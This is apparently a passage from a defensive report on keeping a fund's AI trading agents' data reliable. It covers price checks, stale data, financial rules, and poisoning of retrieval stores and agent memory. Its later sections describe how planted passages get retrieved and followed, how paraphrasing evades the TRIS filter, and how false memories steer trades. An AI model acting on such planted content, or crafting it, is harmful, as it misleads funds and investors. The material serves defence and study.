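The software can then accept the record, quarantine it or reject it. It should reject records that cannot be right as they stand, such as one with a broken signature or no currency. It should quarantine a sudden price of 46 until a second source or a person can confirm or reject it. For each record, a log should keep the original message, its time of arrival, the result of every check and the name of anyone who released it from quarantine. The fund can then find out later what data its agent had when it made a decision. The log also helps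 the fund tune its filters. If people release nine out of ten quarantined prices, the filter is probably too tight.

FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share security information, recommends keeping an inventory of where data came from and what happened to it. Its guide *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025) also warns firms not to assume that a dataset approved for one use is suitable for another. For example, a price that is good enough for a chart may be unsuitable for placing an order.

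### Documents

Most of these checks compare one number with another, so they are hard to apply to text. After the split, the analyst's note still lists Alder's value as $58 a share, and a planner that reads it beside the new price of $25 could conclude that the shares are worth more than twice their price. Software cannot safely correct the note by halving every figure in it, as it can with a column of prices.

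Turning a document into plain text also creates errors. Accountants often print losses in brackets, so if the extraction program drops the brackets from "(12)", a loss of $12 million becomes a profit. A program that misreads the layout of a table can put last year's figures under this year's heading. Checking that the lines of a table add up to the printed total catches some of these errors. For US companies, the software can often compare the figures with the tagged, machine-readable accounts that the companies file alongside the ordinary ones.

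Documents can contain text that human readers don't see, such as white letters on a white page or print too small to notice. An extraction program may copy this text, so the planner reads something different from what a person approved. To look for hidden text, the fund can take a picture of each page, run text recognition on it and compare the result with the extracted text. If a sentence appears only in the extracted text, the fund should quarantine the document. Some hidden text is harmless, such as a description of a chart for blind readers, so a person should check the document before the fund rejects it.

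Even after a clean extraction, the main difficulty is that a claim such as "Alder is recalling its best-selling soup" has no permitted range to check it against. A deliberately planted story may pass every check on its source, date and subject. FS-ISAC's guide points out that a firm often can't know how the material it buys was produced. A vendor's report on expected market movements may contain text from a language model without the buyer knowing. The fund can ask its vendors to disclose this in the contract, but it still has to store their documents as evidence of limited reliability rather than as checked facts.

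### What the rules require

Financial rules make firms responsible for the data they buy, but mostly leave the choice of checks to them. In the United States, Rule 2a-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how funds value their investments. The SEC's *Good Faith Determinations of Fair Value* explains that the rule covers business development companies and all registered investment companies, including mutual funds, and that they have had to comply since September 2022. A fund must use the market price if a quotation is "readily available", and otherwise must estimate a fair value in good faith. Under the rule, whose text FindLaw reproduces, an unreliable quotation does not count as readily available. A fund that owned Berkshire shares in June 2024 therefore could not have valued them at $185 just because the tape showed that price.

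A fund that uses pricing services must have a process for approving, monitoring and evaluating each one, and for challenging its prices. The SEC describes a pricing service as an outside party that regularly supplies estimates to help determine fair value (Federal Register, 2021). An ordinary feed of Alder's stock exchange prices therefore seems not to count as a pricing service, although the reliability condition still applies to it. Before choosing a service, the fund should generally consider its experience, methods, data quality, testing, conflicts of interest and handling of challenges. The SEC worries, for instance, that a service might give generous valuations to keep its customers.

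The SEC had first proposed that funds set written criteria in advance for challenging prices. Many firms objected that fixed thresholds would lead to mechanical challenges of reasonable prices and miss unforeseen problems. The SEC agreed and asked for a process instead. The tick filter presents much the same difficulty. A fund can reasonably use thresholds to select prices for review while also letting people challenge others.

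Rule 2a-5 concerns the values a fund puts on its holdings, not the prices an agent uses to decide whether to trade. If the fund's board gives the job of valuation to the adviser, the rule requires the adviser to keep that work reasonably separate from portfolio management. So an agent that works for the portfolio manager should presumably not choose which vendor's price goes into the fund's accounts.

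The main international standard for banks is BCBS 239, a set of principles that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 2013, mainly for the largest banks. Under these principles, banks should keep their risk data accurate, complete and up to date, and have systems that combine the data largely automatically. They should also reconcile the data with other sources, such as their accounts, measure how accurate the data are and have a way to escalate problems. The bank is responsible for meeting these requirements even when a vendor supplies the data.

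The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), deals with information and communication technology (ICT) risks and has applied since January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, contracts with ICT suppliers must cover matters such as incident reporting, recovery after a failure, audits and termination. DORA defines ICT services as "digital and data services" that a supplier provides through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. One firm asked whether a service has to be both digital and a data service to count, but the regulators rejected the question (ESMA, *Definition on ICT services*, 2025).

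In practice, the regulators treat some market data vendors as ICT suppliers. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical providers, which puts those companies under direct European oversight. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes Bloomberg L.P. and LSEG Data and Risk Limited, but not FactSet or S&P Global. As of 2 December 2026, the list included no company that specialises in AI, but officials expect to add one, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

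ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the oversight examines whether a provider manages ICT risk well enough to keep its services resilient. The oversight does not certify individual prices, so a designated vendor can still send the wrong price for Alder. Britain designated Bloomberg under a similar scheme in November 2026. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* describes oversight under that scheme as limited to particular services that the financial sector depends on.

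The European Banking Authority also published guidelines in September 2026 on suppliers that DORA doesn't cover. Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) notes that the guidelines exclude market information services, so a data service outside DORA's definition would not come under them either.

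## Stale data and the date a fact was true

A record can pass every check on arrival and still become wrong later, even if nobody changes it. Suppose the analyst's $58 valuation of Alder Foods is 20 times the earnings of $2.90 a share that the company forecast in February. In August the company cuts that forecast to $2.50. The February record is now stale, meaning it was once correct but no longer is. At the same multiple, the shares are now worth $50, which is what they trade at, so the note no longer gives a reason to keep them.

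### Four times for one fact

Alder announces the cut on 4 August, which is the time of the event. The new forecast is true from then until Alder changes it again, and this period is its valid time. The fund's connection to its vendor is down that week, so the store doesn't record the cut until 6 August. The agent reads the store on 5 August and still finds $2.90.

The time at which a planning agent reads a fact matters because the text in its context does not update afterward. If the agent fetches a price at 10:00, does some research and writes an order at 10:40, the order is based on a price that is at least 40 minutes old.

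Database researchers, including Pernici, Roddick and colleagues, began work in 1992 on a shared glossary for such systems. They call the time when a fact was in the database its transaction time; "recorded time" is plainer. A database that keeps both valid and recorded time is bitemporal. After 6 August, the fund's bitemporal record of Alder's forecast looks like this:

| Forecast | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
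|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.90 | 10 February | open | 10 February | 6 August |
| $2.90 | 10 February | 4 August | 6 August | open |
| $2.50 | 4 August | open | 6 August | open |

The software never overwrites a row. It closes the first row on 6 August and adds the other two. An "as of" query then gives two dates, a date v in the world and a date r in the fund's records, and returns the row for which

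valid from ≤ v < valid until, and recorded from ≤ r < recorded until

With both v and r set to 5 August, the query returns $2.90, the figure the agent had that day. An investigator asking why the agent kept the shares needs this figure. Changing r to 7 August returns $2.50, the true figure for 5 August, which an analyst studying Alder needs.

The two dates also distinguish a change in a fact from a correction to the record. Suppose Alder reports first-quarter earnings of $0.70 a share in April, then corrects the figure to $0.55 in September. The company's actual earnings for the quarter did not change, so the corrected figure keeps the valid time of January to March and gets a new recorded time of September.

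### Old, unchanged and out of date

Age alone doesn't make a record stale. A loan agreement from 2019 may still bind the company that signed it, while a forecast from last week may already be obsolete. The 2024 annual report remains a good source on 2024 after the 2025 report comes out. A replacement supersedes an earlier document only on questions where their answers differ, so the store should record which document replaced which, and from what date.

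Prices raise a similar problem. If the store shows Alder at $50 all afternoon, the shares may not have traded, or the feed may have stopped. The two cases look identical unless the vendor sends a regular signal that the feed is working. The fund should therefore record the time of the last trade and the time of the last successful contact with the vendor in separate fields.

A cache, a temporary copy that software keeps to avoid fetching the same item twice, can hide the age of data. If the fund's software caches a price for an hour but stamps each reply with the time it was sent, a price that is 59 minutes old looks new. A failed refresh can cause the same problem over a longer period. When a nightly job fails to fetch new earnings estimates, yesterday's estimates stay in place and still look current.

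*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that asks AI agents financial questions, such as a company's latest return on equity. A program recalculates the correct answers every day from a professional data service. Each question specifies how often its answer is expected to change, from daily to annually. If any answer is missing or marked as an error, the evaluation stops instead of using an older value. A fund could apply the same rule to any figure used to place an order.

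Over three consecutive days, the correct answer changed for 70% of the benchmark questions in use. That share is probably higher than for financial data in general, since the benchmark leaves out data that never change. Six models using ordinary web search answered between 70.9% and 76.7% of the questions correctly.

### The United Airlines story of 2008

On 8 September 2008, investors dumped shares in United Airlines' parent company over a bankruptcy from almost six years earlier. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs the episode. The Chicago Tribune had published an article about the bankruptcy on 10 December 2002. On Sunday 7 September 2008, the article appeared among the most viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper, apparently with no date tying it to 2002. A Google News program found and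 indexed it. The next morning, an employee of a financial information company found it while searching for recent bankruptcies and, at about 10:53, sent a summary of it to the Bloomberg Professional service.

United's shares were trading at $11.85. They began to plunge at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, 76% below Friday's close of $12.30. The headline didn't appear on Bloomberg News terminals until about 11:03, so the first sellers had presumably seen the summary or the web page. By the time Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07, the price had recovered to around $8. Bloomberg carried the company's denial at 11:16. Trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25, and the shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day.

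United's shares did not fully recover when the story was corrected. Carvalho and colleagues used the US stock market, an index of airline shares and the price of oil to estimate where the shares would have traded without the story. The shares did not return to that level until the seventh day after the episode. The researchers tested several explanations for the slow recovery and found no support for any of them. On the morning of the episode, shares in four other large American airlines also fell by between 26% and 32% at their lowest points, although the article was not about them.

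Accounts differ on what date the story carried. Schaper, reporting for NPR, relayed the research firm's claim that Google's version was dated 8 September 2008, and a Tribune spokesman's reply that the content was clearly about 2002. Either way, people mistook the date the story surfaced for the date of the event. Ingestion software can easily make the same mistake if it fills an empty date field with the current date. It should leave the field empty and quarantine the article.

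The article also gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at around $12. Software that extracts prices from a story and compares them with stored prices for the same company could have flagged it, but this check would miss the many old stories that mention no price.

Old news can move a price even when it is true. Carvalho and colleagues recount how shares in the biotechnology company EntreMed jumped after a front-page New York Times article about a discovery that *Nature* and the Times itself had covered more than five months earlier. The discovery still mattered to EntreMed's future profits. An agent that discarded every old story would miss such cases, so the fund needs to keep the original date with each story, not just filter stories by age.

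### How old a price may be

For prices, the fund can calculate an age limit. Suppose Alder's daily volatility is 2%, meaning that the standard deviation of its daily price change is 2%. If each day's change is independent of the one before, the variances add up, so the variance over t days is t times the daily variance. The typical move is the square root of that:

typical move = 2% × √t

A trading session in New York lasts 390 minutes, so a price delayed by 15 minutes is off by about 2% × √(15/390) = 0.39%, or about $7,800 on the $2 million holding. After three trading days, the error grows to 2% × √3, or about 3.5%, which is roughly $69,000.

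Solving the formula for t turns a tolerable error into an age limit:

maximum age in days = (tolerable error / daily volatility)²

If the agent is about to sell 10,000 shares worth $500,000, and the fund will accept a typical error of 0.1%, or $500, the age limit for the price is (0.1/2)² = 0.0025 of a session, just under one minute. A quarterly review of whether Alder is too large a share of the $40 million portfolio can tolerate an error of 5%, which would move Alder's weight only from 5% to about 5.2%. The limit is then (5/2)² = 6.25 trading days. A stored price that is too old for the order can still be good enough for the review, so the limit should depend on how the price is used rather than be fixed for each record.

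About a third of moves are larger than the typical one. To keep about 95% of errors within its tolerance, the fund has to use half the tolerance in the formula, which divides the age limit by four. The limit is then about 15 seconds for the order and a day and a half for the review.

Volatility also changes. If it triples to 6% on the day of a recall, the one-minute limit shrinks to between six and seven seconds, so a limit that the fund set in a quiet month is much too loose. The software can recalculate the limit from recent prices, but the estimate will lag behind a sudden shock. The formula counts only trading time, so it counts none between Friday's close and Monday's open, even if Alder announces a recall on Saturday. Orders at the open need a separate rule, such as requiring a price from that morning.

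Programs that run on blockchains often enforce an age limit in a single line of code. A lending program, for example, has to value a borrower's collateral, and it reads the price from a feed that also gives the time of its last update. A typical check is:

`require(block.timestamp - updatedAt <= maxAge);`

A smart contract can calculate a price's age by subtracting the time of its last update from the current time on the blockchain. If the age exceeds a set maximum, the transaction fails and no money moves. Many feeds publish a new price when the market has moved by a set percentage, or after a fixed interval if it hasn't. The age limit should be slightly longer than that interval. With a feed that updates at least hourly, a ten-minute limit would reject correct prices in a calm market, while a 24-hour limit would accept prices from a feed that had failed hours earlier.

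A fund can add the same test to its reference monitor, which would then reject any order based on a price older than the limit. The test needs the time at which the price applied, but a cache or a compact reply may have dropped that time.

It makes more sense to tie a document's expiry to events than to the square-root formula. A share price drifts all day, but Alder's forecast stays the same for months and then changes in one announcement. The analyst's note, for example, could be marked for review whenever Alder reports results or changes its forecast.

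### Why similarity search is blind to dates

Even if the store contains the new forecast, the agent may retrieve the old one. "Alder expects to earn $2.90 a share" and "Alder expects to earn $2.50 a share" have almost the same embedding, and adding the year to each barely separates them. *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (Han, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) notes that sentences giving a company's revenue for 2021 and for 2022 tend to get nearly identical embeddings.

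*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested similarity search on facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. The search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 test questions about the present. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%. But the top five results still contained both the current and an outdated version for 97% of questions, and one of the two models that read the results did worse after the sorting.

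Replacing the old statement when a new one arrived worked better. It put the current version first for 97.2% of questions and left no mixtures in the top five, as long as every statement used the full name. When later statements used short forms of the name, the figure fell to 16.9%, because the software could no longer match statements about the same fact. A fund can avoid much of this problem by attaching a standard security code at ingestion. It should also mark old statements as superseded instead of deleting them, so that "as of" queries can still retrieve them.

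Company filings pose the same problem on a larger scale, since much of the wording recurs every year. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 2,472 US filings by 43 companies. For questions that track one company over several years, a search that matches exact words found evidence from the right years in 94.3% of cases, against 74.7% for embeddings trained on financial text. A year such as "2023" is a distinctive word but has little effect on a passage's general meaning. But finding the right year was not enough to answer correctly. With retrieved passages, GPT-5 correctly answered at most 18.8% of a sample of these questions. The best model given the right passages scored 43.5% on the full set, and human experts scored 85.9%.

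Han and colleagues instead made time part of the index. Their system uses a language model to extract each fact with its date, works out which period a question concerns, and ignores facts from other periods. On questions about 384 earnings call transcripts from 24 companies, it got 59.9% of the content of its answers right, compared with 38.5% for ordinary RAG. The same model reached 90.2% when given the correct evidence directly, so most of the remaining errors seem to come from failing to find the evidence. A language model graded the answers, so the exact figures are less certain than the gap between them.

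A rule that always prefers the newest document would fail on questions about the past. In France, the standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022, under the same article of the tax code. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested eleven models on 209 questions about tax law at particular dates. With an index of current law only, the models averaged 2.7%. With an index of all versions and a search that used the date in the question, they averaged 98.3%. The low score is partly by design, because the questions were chosen so that the current text could not answer them. The high score is more informative because it shows that models can answer nearly all such questions once the software handles the dates. A fund's filings and forecasts are messier than a tax code, in which every version has an official start and end date.

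### What models do with outdated passages

If old and new passages both reach the planner, it has to choose between them. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a RAG benchmark, tests how well models do this. It contains 96,124 questions, generated from sentences in which a fact changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. Each question has a current and an outdated answer, and 10,000 of the questions are used to evaluate models. A correct answer scores 1, an admission of ignorance 0, and a wrong or misleading answer −1.

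Their search engine returned an outdated document in the top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Favouring recent documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated result to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%.

The next test gave models three passages, one of which contained the current answer. The table shows each model's average score, in percent, when the other two were irrelevant and when one of them was outdated.

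| Model | Two irrelevant passages | One irrelevant, one outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 48.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1 | 34.6 |

The models made this mistake even though the prompt gave the current date and the date of each passage, and told them to prefer the latest information. The effect of passage order varied by model. The largest did best with the newest passage first, and the smallest with the newest last. These models are now old and were small even in 2024. Ouyang and colleagues also caution that monthly snapshots cannot represent a field that changes as fast as the stock market.

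Newer models have the same weakness. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals of official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and platform policy. It counts only cases in which a model answered correctly without a document and wrongly after reading an outdated one. A single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5.

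Outdated documents overturned 30% of one smaller model's answers and 37% of another's when the prompt only supplied the document, and 66% and 75% when it also told the models to follow the document over their own knowledge. Part of that increase simply reflects the models following the instruction. But funds have good reason to give their agents this instruction, since a model's memory of share prices and forecasts is usually worse than the store.

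The most useful result for a fund is that telling models when old advice stopped applying changed their answers more than telling them today's date. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals and showed models the same old document with two different dates for "today", one before the rule changed and one after. Those dates alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also gave the date the old advice ended, one large model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Another switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence, and in all 50 when it was in a small table.

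If the agent retrieves Alder's February forecast, the software should put a plain notice beside it, such as "Valid until 4 August; Alder now forecasts $2.50." With only the date "10 February", the planner has to infer that something has changed. If the question is only about the present, leaving out the old forecast is safer still. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a small study of two Qwen models, found that replacing an unrelated statement with an obsolete one made both models less accurate, even though the current statement was also present. Every answer that went from right to wrong after the replacement gave the obsolete value.

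### Look-ahead in testing

Before a fund lets its agent trade, it will probably backtest the agent on past data. The danger then is look-ahead, the opposite of using stale data. Look-ahead means using data that were not yet available at the time of the simulated decision, and it makes an agent look better than it is.

For example, if the store keeps only the latest figure, a backtest of May will give the agent Alder's corrected first-quarter earnings of $0.55 a share, when an agent trading in May would have seen $0.70. The backtested agent sells in May and avoids the fall in the share price in September, when Alder admitted the mistake. An "as of" query with the world date in the first quarter and the recorded date in May returns $0.70, provided the fund was collecting the data at the time. If the fund bought ten years of history last week, every row has last week as its recorded date. The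 fund then has to use the date each figure first became public, and should check that the vendor supplies original figures as well as corrected ones.

Text is harder to date. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a RAG database with imprecise timestamps can put future information into a historical query. Even a precise date may mislead. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) points out that many web pages change after publication but keep their original date. For example, an article dated 3 May could include a paragraph added in June. The fund can therefore rely only on copies saved at the time.

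Several benchmarks from November 2026 include such checks. For *FinCutBench* (2026), reviewers separately check the period a statistic covers, its release time and the date in the question. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) replays headlines by the minute of publication and tests whether later data could have affected an earlier decision. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) lets agents find their own data and build their own backtests. It then inspects the results with ordinary programs and fails any run that used information before it was available.

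Controls on the store cannot remove what the model learned in training. A model whose training data run to the end of the year may have learned that Alder's shares fell in September. The cleanest remedy is to test the model on a period after its training data end, which limits the fund to a few months of data if the model is recent. StockBench tested agents this way on large American companies from March to July 2025, and most of them failed to beat buying and holding the shares.

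## Poisoned and unlabelled documents in the knowledge store

Alder's old earnings forecast was at least true when the company published it, but other documents in the store may never have been true. In knowledge poisoning, an attacker adds content crafted to turn up in later searches and steer the agent's output. A store can also mislead an agent without an attacker. If it doesn't preserve a claim's source, the agent may treat a stranger's guess as the fund's own research.

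### Outside text in an internal store

The fund runs its knowledge store, but outsiders wrote much of its content. Brokers e-mail their research to the fund's analysts, companies send presentations, and employees upload consultants' reports and articles from the web. The fund's agents also add their own notes and summaries. If the software indexes a shared mailbox, anyone who knows the address can add a document about Alder Foods by sending an e-mail. A fund that checks its vendors' feeds carefully may still index that mailbox without checks because it considers the mailbox internal.

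An attacker with more access could tamper with the index instead. FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, warns that someone with write access could add misleading embeddings to a vector store. People can't read an embedding, so nobody is likely to notice one that doesn't match its text. The fund can look for mismatches by recomputing the embeddings from the stored passages and comparing them with those in the index.

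### How a planted passage works

A planted passage has to meet two conditions. The search must return it for the question the attacker cares about, and the model must then follow it rather than the genuine passages beside it:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(followed | retrieved)

If the search returns a false note for 90% of questions about Alder, and the model follows it in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 45% of the time.

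PoisonedRAG, the attack that most later work builds on, uses a separate part of each passage to meet each of the two conditions. One part matches the question, and the other states the false answer in an authoritative tone. In the simplest version, the matching part repeats the question. In the earlier example with two numbers per vector, the genuine recall story scored 0.96 against the manager's question. A passage that opens with that question could score close to 1 and rank above the story. A stronger version uses access to the embedding model to search for words that raise the score.

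*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that five such passages per question, about 0.0002% of a collection of millions, were enough for a success rate of roughly 90%. The size of the collection gives little protection because the planted passages only have to outrank the few genuine ones on the same subject. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) cites a higher figure of 98.2% for ten passages, but that measures only how often the passages were retrieved.

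The number of planted passages can strongly affect whether the attack works. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, ran the attack with searches that returned 50 passages per question. One planted passage never changed the answer, while five changed it 66% of the time. The search could find plenty of competing text for these general-knowledge questions.

### When one false document is enough

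A single poisoned document can mislead an agent if nothing contradicts it. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studied agents that use 8,651 write-ups to analyse security flaws in software. The researchers spent 30 to 60 minutes writing each false write-up in the style of a public post. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in the false write-up.

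With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent followed the false claim for seven of eleven real flaws. All seven were too recent for the model's training data, and the false claims concerned software behaviour the agent could not check from the material it had. It rejected the false claims about three older, well-documented flaws and one recent flaw. For the recent flaw, it cited specific knowledge of the software, although an earlier model had accepted the same claim. In a separate set of nine challenges with no competing write-ups, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro followed the false claim every time. All of these models now have successors, which may know enough to reject more of the claims.

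Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what the agent can check. It can test some claims against the material in front of it and others against what the model learned in training. It nearly always accepts claims it can't test in either way. The explanation fits the results partly because the researchers used those results to help decide which group a claim belonged to. It is still plausible, though, and worrying for a fund. An agent can check a claim about Alder's past sales against the company's accounts, but not a claim that Alder's largest customer will leave next month. If few analysts follow the company, the store may hold nothing else on the subject.

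Adoption fell from 100% to about zero in five challenges when the agent was told to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not. The agent could then fall back on the software's source code. A fund's agent often has no equivalent, so the same instruction might only produce a warning that the claim is unverified. Retrieving more sources also helped, but only if some of them were correct. When a plan depends mainly on one claim that the agent cannot verify, Park and colleagues recommend finding more evidence or asking a person.

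### Gaps in the defences

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 135 works published up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 start by tampering with the stored collection. Only four of the 56 that mainly present defences start with the collection, while 33 act during or after retrieval and 19 protect confidential data. Researchers have therefore put far more work into detecting poisoned documents once retrieval begins than into keeping them out of the store.

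In many experiments, the attacker knows the exact question in advance. A real attacker would more likely want to influence the answer to every question about Alder, however the manager words it. Xu and colleagues count 31 attack papers with such broad aims, including some that extract private data. Only two defence papers address broad attacks, and both deal with leaks rather than false answers.

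The survey also warns against ranking defences by their published success rates, since each study chooses its own attacker and conditions. Few studies test attackers who know about the defence, but RobustRAG does. It processes each passage separately and then combines the results, so a limited number of bad passages cannot control the answer. It guarantees 69–71% accuracy on one set of multiple-choice questions and 31–38% on the open-ended version. The guarantee requires genuine evidence to outweigh the planted evidence, which a fund cannot assume for a company with little coverage.

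### The TRIS filter

Munir and colleagues built TRIS, a filter that sits between the search and the model that writes the answer. It has three layers:

1. A second embedding model converts the retrieved passages into new vectors. The software sorts these into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest group.
2. A word comparison discards any passage whose first 20 tokens overlap too much with the question.
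3. A language model answers the question from its own knowledge, then judges each passage separately. It discards a passage that strongly contradicts its answer, unless there is evidence of a legitimate update. If it cannot judge a passage, it keeps it.

The recommended setting always uses the first two layers and calls the third only when they disagree. On 100 questions from each of three public datasets, this reduced the success rate of the simple attack from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14% and from 64% to 4%. Most of the reduction came from the word comparison, which by itself lowered the rate to 4% on the first dataset, Natural Questions.

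An attacker can get past the word comparison by paraphrasing the question, and nearly all the paraphrased passages still reached the top 50. On Natural Questions, this adaptive attack succeeded 45% of the time without a filter and 32% with the first two layers. Running the third layer on every question cut that to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. The third layer added about 16 to 19 seconds per question, compared with roughly 0.35 seconds for a query with only the first two layers. A portfolio manager can wait that long for research on Alder, but a price fetched before the check could by then be too old for an order, given the 15-second limit calculated earlier.

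Financial news is especially hard for TRIS to filter. When Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after the model's training, the third layer could not judge any of the passages and kept them all, though the first two layers still removed every planted one. But against a paraphrased false report about Alder, the fund would probably have only the grouping layer, which needs plenty of passages. When the search returned only five, the attack succeeded between 85% and 93% of the time despite the filter.

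The main tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, so a newer one might give different results. Munir and colleagues have not tested an attacker who also knows which second embedding model the filter uses, or one who knows its thresholds. They withdrew their claim that the filter beats TrustRAG, a rival filter, against adaptive attacks after a fairer comparison on 30 questions found no clear difference.

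### Small edits to genuine documents

An attacker can also alter a genuine document rather than write a new one. Giri and colleagues tested a detector on several kinds of tampering, with about 15 poisoned samples for each. It caught all the planted instructions and about half of the added contradictions, but only 20% of the subtle changes in wording and none of the swapped names or numbers. With so few samples, the true detection rate for swaps could be as high as 20%.

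Their scoring formula helps explain the misses:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer, C how well they agree with one another, and P how likely they are to be poisoned. Suppose someone changes Alder's forecast from $2.50 to $2.90 in a stored report, and the agent repeats $2.90. The passage supports the answer, so F might be 0.8, and if nothing else in the store mentions the forecast, C might be 0.8 too. P averaged about 0.32 for swapped names and numbers, which would give this answer a score of 0.77, well above the 0.5 needed to pass.

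The fund is more likely to catch this edit by checking the document's history. If it keeps the vendor's original message and signature, it can show that the stored figure has changed. Xu and colleagues also recommend relying on provenance, the record of where an item came from and what was done to it, rather than on whether the text looks odd.

### A summary that loses its source

In May, someone sends an unsigned note to the fund's research mailbox. The sender claims that Alder's largest customer is about to leave and that earnings will fall to $1.80 a share. At the analyst's usual multiple of 20, the shares would be worth $36. A research agent reads this note and the analyst's own, which values the shares at $58, and saves a summary in the fund's research folder: "Customer loss likely. Value $36 to $58." The software lists the summary's author as "Research".

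In June, the portfolio manager asks another agent for the fund's view of Alder. The agent retrieves the summary, takes the middle of the range, $47, and recommends selling because the shares trade at $50. The fund's only analyst on the company still thinks they are worth $58. The error came from saving the note's claim without its source. Nobody broke into anything, and the sender may have believed the claim.

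Repetition can also make the mistake look corroborated. If a third agent uses the summary in a review of food companies, the store then holds three documents that mention the lost customer. A planner might count them as three independent sources, even though the summary and the review both derive from the unsigned note.

Biba's low-water-mark rule, extended to saved notes, would prevent this. If the fund puts unsigned outside material at level 0, below even the vendor's news, the summary also gets level 0, even though the analyst's note is at level 2. The June agent can still read the summary, but the software won't present it as the fund's view or let it support an order. Because the rule counts every document in the agent's context, one doubtful note could lower the level of a whole day's work. The fund can limit this by starting a fresh context for each summary, so that a summary written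 from the analyst's note alone keeps level 2.

An analyst could also investigate the claim about the customer. If it turns out to be true, the analyst should endorse that claim in a new, signed record. Raising the level of the whole summary would also endorse the $1.80 forecast, which nobody has checked.

### Poisoning an agent's memory

Many agents keep a long-term memory, a small knowledge store where they record preferences, past tasks and lessons for later sessions. Xu and colleagues describe three attacks, called AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in such a memory to affect later searches, plans or actions. An attacker may need to reach the agent only once, because the false record stays until somebody removes it.

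FINOS's *Agent State Persistence Poisoning* applies the idea to finance. A false memory might lead a trading agent to make particular trades or ignore certain signs of risk, or lead a payments agent to approve every transaction for a particular account. An attacker could plant it through an ordinary conversation, by directly changing the stored files, or through the process that decides which memories to keep. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they show what a fund should test for but not how often such attacks would work.

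A false memory can cause losses even if it contains no instructions. Suppose the Alder agent reads an e-mail claiming that the shares always recover within a day of a recall, and saves this as a lesson. Months later, a real recall cuts the price from $50 to $44, and the agent waits for a recovery instead of selling 10,000 shares at $49 on the way down. If the price stays at $44, the delay costs the fund $50,000. By then, the agent may have no record that the lesson came from a stranger's e-mail.

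*Secure agent memory and state*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns of a similar problem with a model's made-up facts. If an agent saves them unchecked, later sessions build on them. AWS recommends checking everything that enters the memory, including tool results, messages from other agents and the agent's own summaries. It also recommends keeping every earlier version and using a cryptographic code to check each memory for tampering whenever the agent reads it, though a false lesson that the agent saved in the normal way would still pass the tampering check.

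### What each passage's record should hold

To apply these rules, the fund has to store a record with every passage. For the May note and the summary, the records might look like this:

| Field | Unsigned note | Agent's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Source | E-mail from an unconfirmed sender | The fund's research agent |
| Writer | Unknown | Agent run 4117, with the model's version |
| Dates | Received 11 May; no date in the text | Written 12 May; review at Alder's next results |
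| Checks passed | Virus scan | None on the customer claim |
| Parent documents | None known | Unsigned note; analyst's note |
| Integrity level | 0 | 0 |
| Permitted readers | Research desk | Research desk |

Ordinary software should fill in these fields, since a language model could leave out a parent or copy a false source from the text. A July 2026 draft on agent memory, available from the IETF, the main internet standards body, similarly proposes explicit controls on each memory's provenance and lifetime. It treats the model's context as a temporary view rather than the authoritative record.

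Access rights also follow the parent links. A summary is only as reliable as its least reliable parent, but it may be as confidential as its most confidential one. If the research desk may read the analyst's note but only two people may read a file on a possible takeover of Alder, only those two should be able to read a summary of both. FINOS's *Preserving Source Data Access Controls in AI Systems* therefore asks firms to document the permissions on each source before or during ingestion. Write permissions matter too, so the research agent could have its own drafts folder, and only people could move documents into the fund's official research.

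When someone doubts the unsigned note, the software should quarantine it and everything derived from it, following the links from the note to the summary, and from there to the food company review and any saved memories. An agent can then rewrite the review without the summary. The fund should also check its logs for answers and orders that used any of these documents. Without such logs, it has to work out afterwards which passages were responsible, which researchers have developed tools to do. Even a complete log shows only what the model had in its context, not which passage changed its answer.

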